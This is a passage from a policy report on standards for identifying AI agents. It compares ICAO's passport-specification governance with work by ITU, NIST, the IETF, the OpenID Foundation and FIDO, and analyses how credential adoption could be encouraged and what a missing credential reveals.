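A fairly small group of states and experts writes the passport specifications. The New Technologies Working Group does much of the preparation. About 50 people attend its meetings in person and 20 online, representing roughly 20 states and several international organisations, including INTERPOL and the airlines' trade association. Between the advisory group's meetings in 2023 and 2025, the working group met in Tokyo, Copenhagen, Ottawa and Bern.

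A new specification typically passes through several hands:

1. The working group identifies a problem and looks for solutions, sometimes from companies. In 2024 it invited ideas from industry, received 40 submissions from 24 vendors, and chose 28 for presentation.
2. Experts from a committee of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, draft the text on the working group's behalf.
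3. ICAO's Technical Advisory Group reviews the result. Its meeting in November 2025 had 65 participants from 26 member states, plus nine observers.
4. The advisory group reports to the Air Transport Committee, a body of ICAO's Council that also assigns its tasks.

Only about a tenth of ICAO's members take part in the working group. Its small size makes detailed work possible, but the specifications may suit participating states better than the rest. For example, problems with single names are still under study more than 40 years after the first edition of Doc 9303.

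Border authorities also seem to have had less influence than passport offices. The working group plans to look for ways to improve its relations with border authorities, and for decades Doc 9303 gave issuers detailed instructions while leaving much of the checking to each state. This may be one reason checking lagged behind issuance. A group that designs agent credentials should include airlines, shops and banks from the beginning, because they will have to pay for the checks.

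A separate board runs the directory. According to ICAO, participants nominate the board's 15 members and the ICAO Council appoints them. The 2026 members include China, Japan, the United States, several European countries, Cameroon, Nigeria and Uganda. The board sets the procedure for fees, handles complaints and manages the contract with the operator. A five-person executive body meets at least twice a year and reviews the operator's monthly reports. Neither the board nor the executive body can make a state join the directory or use it.

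ICAO's arrangement, in which participants pay for the directory and choose the people who supervise it, would suit a directory of agent issuers quite well because no single company would control the fees. But most of the participants that share ICAO's 15 supervisory seats both issue passports and check them. Agent issuers and verifiers are often different companies, so the seats would have to be divided between them. Otherwise issuers could set rules that suited themselves but were burdensome for verifiers.

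### The bodies now working on agents

No organisation has ICAO's role for AI agents, but several are working on parts of it. ITU has the broadest plans. Its focus group on trust and identity was due to meet for the first time on 30 November and 1 December 2026, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. ITU appears to have published no results by 5 December, and the next meeting is in Geneva on 26 and 27 January 2027.

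A focus group does preparatory work for standards but doesn't adopt them. Under its terms of reference, this one will collect use cases, define terms, compare ways of establishing trust and recommend what others should standardise. ITU also suggests that the group study what a proof of delegation should contain, and how agent identity fits with Mastercard's and Visa's payment schemes. Agent protocols and AI governance are out of scope. The group could therefore describe what B's credential should contain, but others would have to define the protocol that carries it.

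Anyone with relevant expertise can take part, and the group approves its documents by consensus. Its co-chairs come from the companies Thales and Cognizant, and its vice-chairs from Huawei and Knostic. ICAO's advisory group, by contrast, elected an American government delegate as its chair. Company leadership makes sense for credentials that companies will issue, but Thales also sells identity systems, so airlines and consumer groups have good reason to attend.

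The focus group reports to Study Group 17, ITU's expert group for security standards, which also has its own work on agents. ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the IETF, lists 25 work items on agents, 17 of them new in June. One would define a common data model for an agent's identity, including its links to the parties that control it and to the AI model it uses. Existing formats differ most on these links. Another item examines security flaws in OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework.

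By the end of June the study group had approved none of the 25 items. One, on security requirements for AI systems in general, had reached the stage where ITU consults its member states before approval.

The letter also shows how much the work overlaps. The study group asked the IETF to map its projects against the 25 items, to work on a common way of identifying people and agents, and to explore aligning the leadership of the two organisations. A month later it invited the OpenID Foundation to the focus group, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026).

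In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a narrower approach. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes to demonstrate how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST took comments until 2 April. In June, its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the project as "potential", with its scope undecided. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents isn't binding, but its frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and procurement standards.

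The OpenID Foundation, which published South's white paper, is extending its login standard so it can express that one party is acting on behalf of another. The foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* says this extension can also support AI systems. The foundation also runs conformance programmes in which developers test whether their software follows a specification, much as passport experts did in Sydney and Singapore.

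| Body | Mandate | Output on agents so far | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU's focus group | Prepare for standards on trust and identity | Terms of reference | None |
| ITU-T Study Group 17 | Write ITU's security standards | 25 work items, none approved by June | None, unless a state writes a standard into law |
| NIST | Develop standards and guidance | A concept paper | None directly, but agencies can use its guidance in contracts |
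| IETF | Write internet protocols | A working-group draft on signed requests and several individual drafts | None |
| OpenID Foundation | Write login standards | A white paper and work on delegation | None, though customers can demand conformance |
| FIDO Alliance | Write standards for logins, and now agent payments | Two frameworks from Google and Mastercard, under revision | None directly, but card networks can adopt the results in their rules |

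LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups for Trust* describes a working group at the Decentralized Identity Foundation that scheduled its first meeting for September 2025. The group planned to start with use cases for delegated authority and to reuse existing standards where they were good enough.

*UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) points out that ITU sets standards but doesn't enforce them, and that companies may establish their own in practice before ITU finishes. This seems likely for payments, because members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance's group, and those companies could require banks and merchants to use the specification they write. D might have a payment standard for agents well before it has one for fare searches.

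ICAO lacks direct power, but its members control borders and can put pressure on passport issuers. The United States did this when it made chips that met ICAO's specification a condition of visa-free travel. Agent standards will need partners with similar leverage, most likely large businesses, card networks and governments.

### How many agents identify themselves

There seems to be no count for agents as clear as ICAO's count of directory participants. The available evidence comes from individual companies and surveys and measures different things.

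Some large providers have begun to identify their agents. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests, but OpenAI doesn't say how many websites check the signatures. Visa has reported agent purchases in Europe, which is evidence that a credential scheme can work with real merchants. But Visa sells the scheme, and it doesn't say what share of agent purchases the scheme covers.

Companies often identify their own agents poorly. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, nearly half of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, and Constantin reports that many can't say how many agents they run or what each is allowed to do. Such a company would struggle to give an outside issuer an accurate list of its agents. Surveys like these often come from companies that sell identity or security products, whose customers may have more agents, or worry more about them, than other businesses do.

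Even good figures on signing would overstate the protection. A credential makes a difference only if the agent has one, the business recognises its issuer, and the business checks it. If these were independent, the share of requests with a useful check would be

- P = a × k × v,

where a is the share of agents with credentials, k the share of those credentials whose issuer the business recognises, and v the share of businesses that check. With a = 50 percent, k = 60 percent and v = 40 percent, P is only 12 percent. The true figure could be higher, because the largest agent firms deal mostly with large websites, and both are more likely to take part.

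D could measure its own share cheaply. Before it started refusing agents, its servers could record whether each agent's request had a valid signature, a bad one, one from an unknown issuer or none. After a few months, D would know whether checking was worth the cost, which CBP did not know in 2014. If several airlines published their totals, B would also learn how many airlines were ready to check.

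### What could speed up adoption

Government procurement is the easiest place to start. A government that buys travel for its employees could require its travel suppliers to give their AI agents credentials and to book through airlines that check them. This wouldn't need a new law, and the government could change the requirement at the next contract if the format turned out badly. But it would have to ask for evidence that suppliers were meeting both requirements. A contract that demanded only credentials would repeat the American mistake of requiring e-passports with signed chips without verifying the signatures, and someone would pay for signatures that no airline checked. Procurement also reaches few of the small firms that sell only to consumers.

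**Payment rules** are stronger because nearly every online shop wants to accept cards. The card networks' liability rules led many American shops to buy chip readers, and a similar rule could make D bear the loss from a purchase if it hadn't checked the mandate. Small merchants would need time and simple software, or the rule would shift fraud losses onto those least able to prevent them. The rule also wouldn't stop an agent from holding seats without paying.

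**Platform access** can cover those cases. D could let agents with credentials make ten searches a second and hold a seat for two hours, while limiting others to slower searches and 15-minute holds. Like visa-free travel, this gives the issuer's customers something they want. Companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for many websites, could check signatures on behalf of small sites that would never install the software. Platforms should publish their conditions so that a platform with its own agent can't quietly shut out rivals.

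**Law** can bind issuers and verifiers at the same time, as it did with caller ID in the United States. It can also protect people who have no bargaining power, such as a customer whose assistant was wrongly refused. But a law takes time to pass and longer to correct. A legislature choosing a format today would have only drafts to choose from, and a rule in one country wouldn't bind a provider in another. For now, a law might require firms whose agents make purchases to identify themselves in some verifiable way, and leave the format open until one has worked in practice.

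Payment rules look most promising for purchases, because the networks can change them quickly and give verifiers a financial reason to check. For searches and free bookings, D and other large websites will probably have to act themselves. Procurement could supply the first customers in both cases. Broader laws make more sense once there is a working scheme to extend, as there was when ICAO made machine-readable passports compulsory.

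### Agents that carry no credential

The objection that credentials won't stop malicious agents, because their operators won't apply for them, is partly right. A credential identifies agents whose operators accept responsibility for them, and it can't detect the others. If a verifier lets agents without a credential do everything that agents with one can do, a criminal has no reason to apply.

Arriving at a border without a passport has consequences. The 12 people arrested in the United States presented fraudulent documents because they could hardly have entered with none. Agents without credentials would also face consequences if D reserved the riskiest actions, such as buying with a customer's stored card or holding many seats, for agents that had them. A criminal would then have to steal a credential or trick an issuer, and either could leave evidence for investigators to follow.

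But unlike travellers at a border, D's human customers don't prove who they are before looking at fares. They use ordinary browsers, and a malicious agent can control a browser and pretend to be one of them. D can limit each anonymous visitor to one request every ten seconds, a hundredth of the rate it allows agents with credentials, but an attacker with a thousand internet addresses could still send 100 requests a second. D would therefore need its existing defences against fraud and automated traffic just as much as before.

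How much D can learn from a missing credential depends on how many honest agents have one. Suppose 1 percent of the agents that contact D are malicious and none of those has a credential. If a share a of the honest agents does, the probability that an agent without a credential is malicious is

- 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − a)).

| Honest agents with credentials | Chance that an agent without one is malicious |
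|---|---|
| 5% | About 1% |
| 50% | About 2% |
| 90% | About 9% |
| 99% | About 50% |

In the early years, then, D could infer almost nothing from a missing credential, and refusing agents without one would mostly turn away honest customers. Even at 90 percent adoption, ten of every eleven agents without a credential would be honest. Their operators would include hobbyists, new firms and people like customer C, who might run an assistant at home. D should give agents without credentials a slower route with lower limits, and refuse them outright only for actions that could do serious damage.

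The objection also leaves out what D gains from honest agents. If agents carry no credentials, D can't easily tell B's assistant from a ticket reseller's program, so it may block both and lose the sale. A credential lets D serve B's customers faster and complain to B if something goes wrong. D gets these benefits even if no criminal applies for a credential, and they can start as soon as B and a few other large firms take part.
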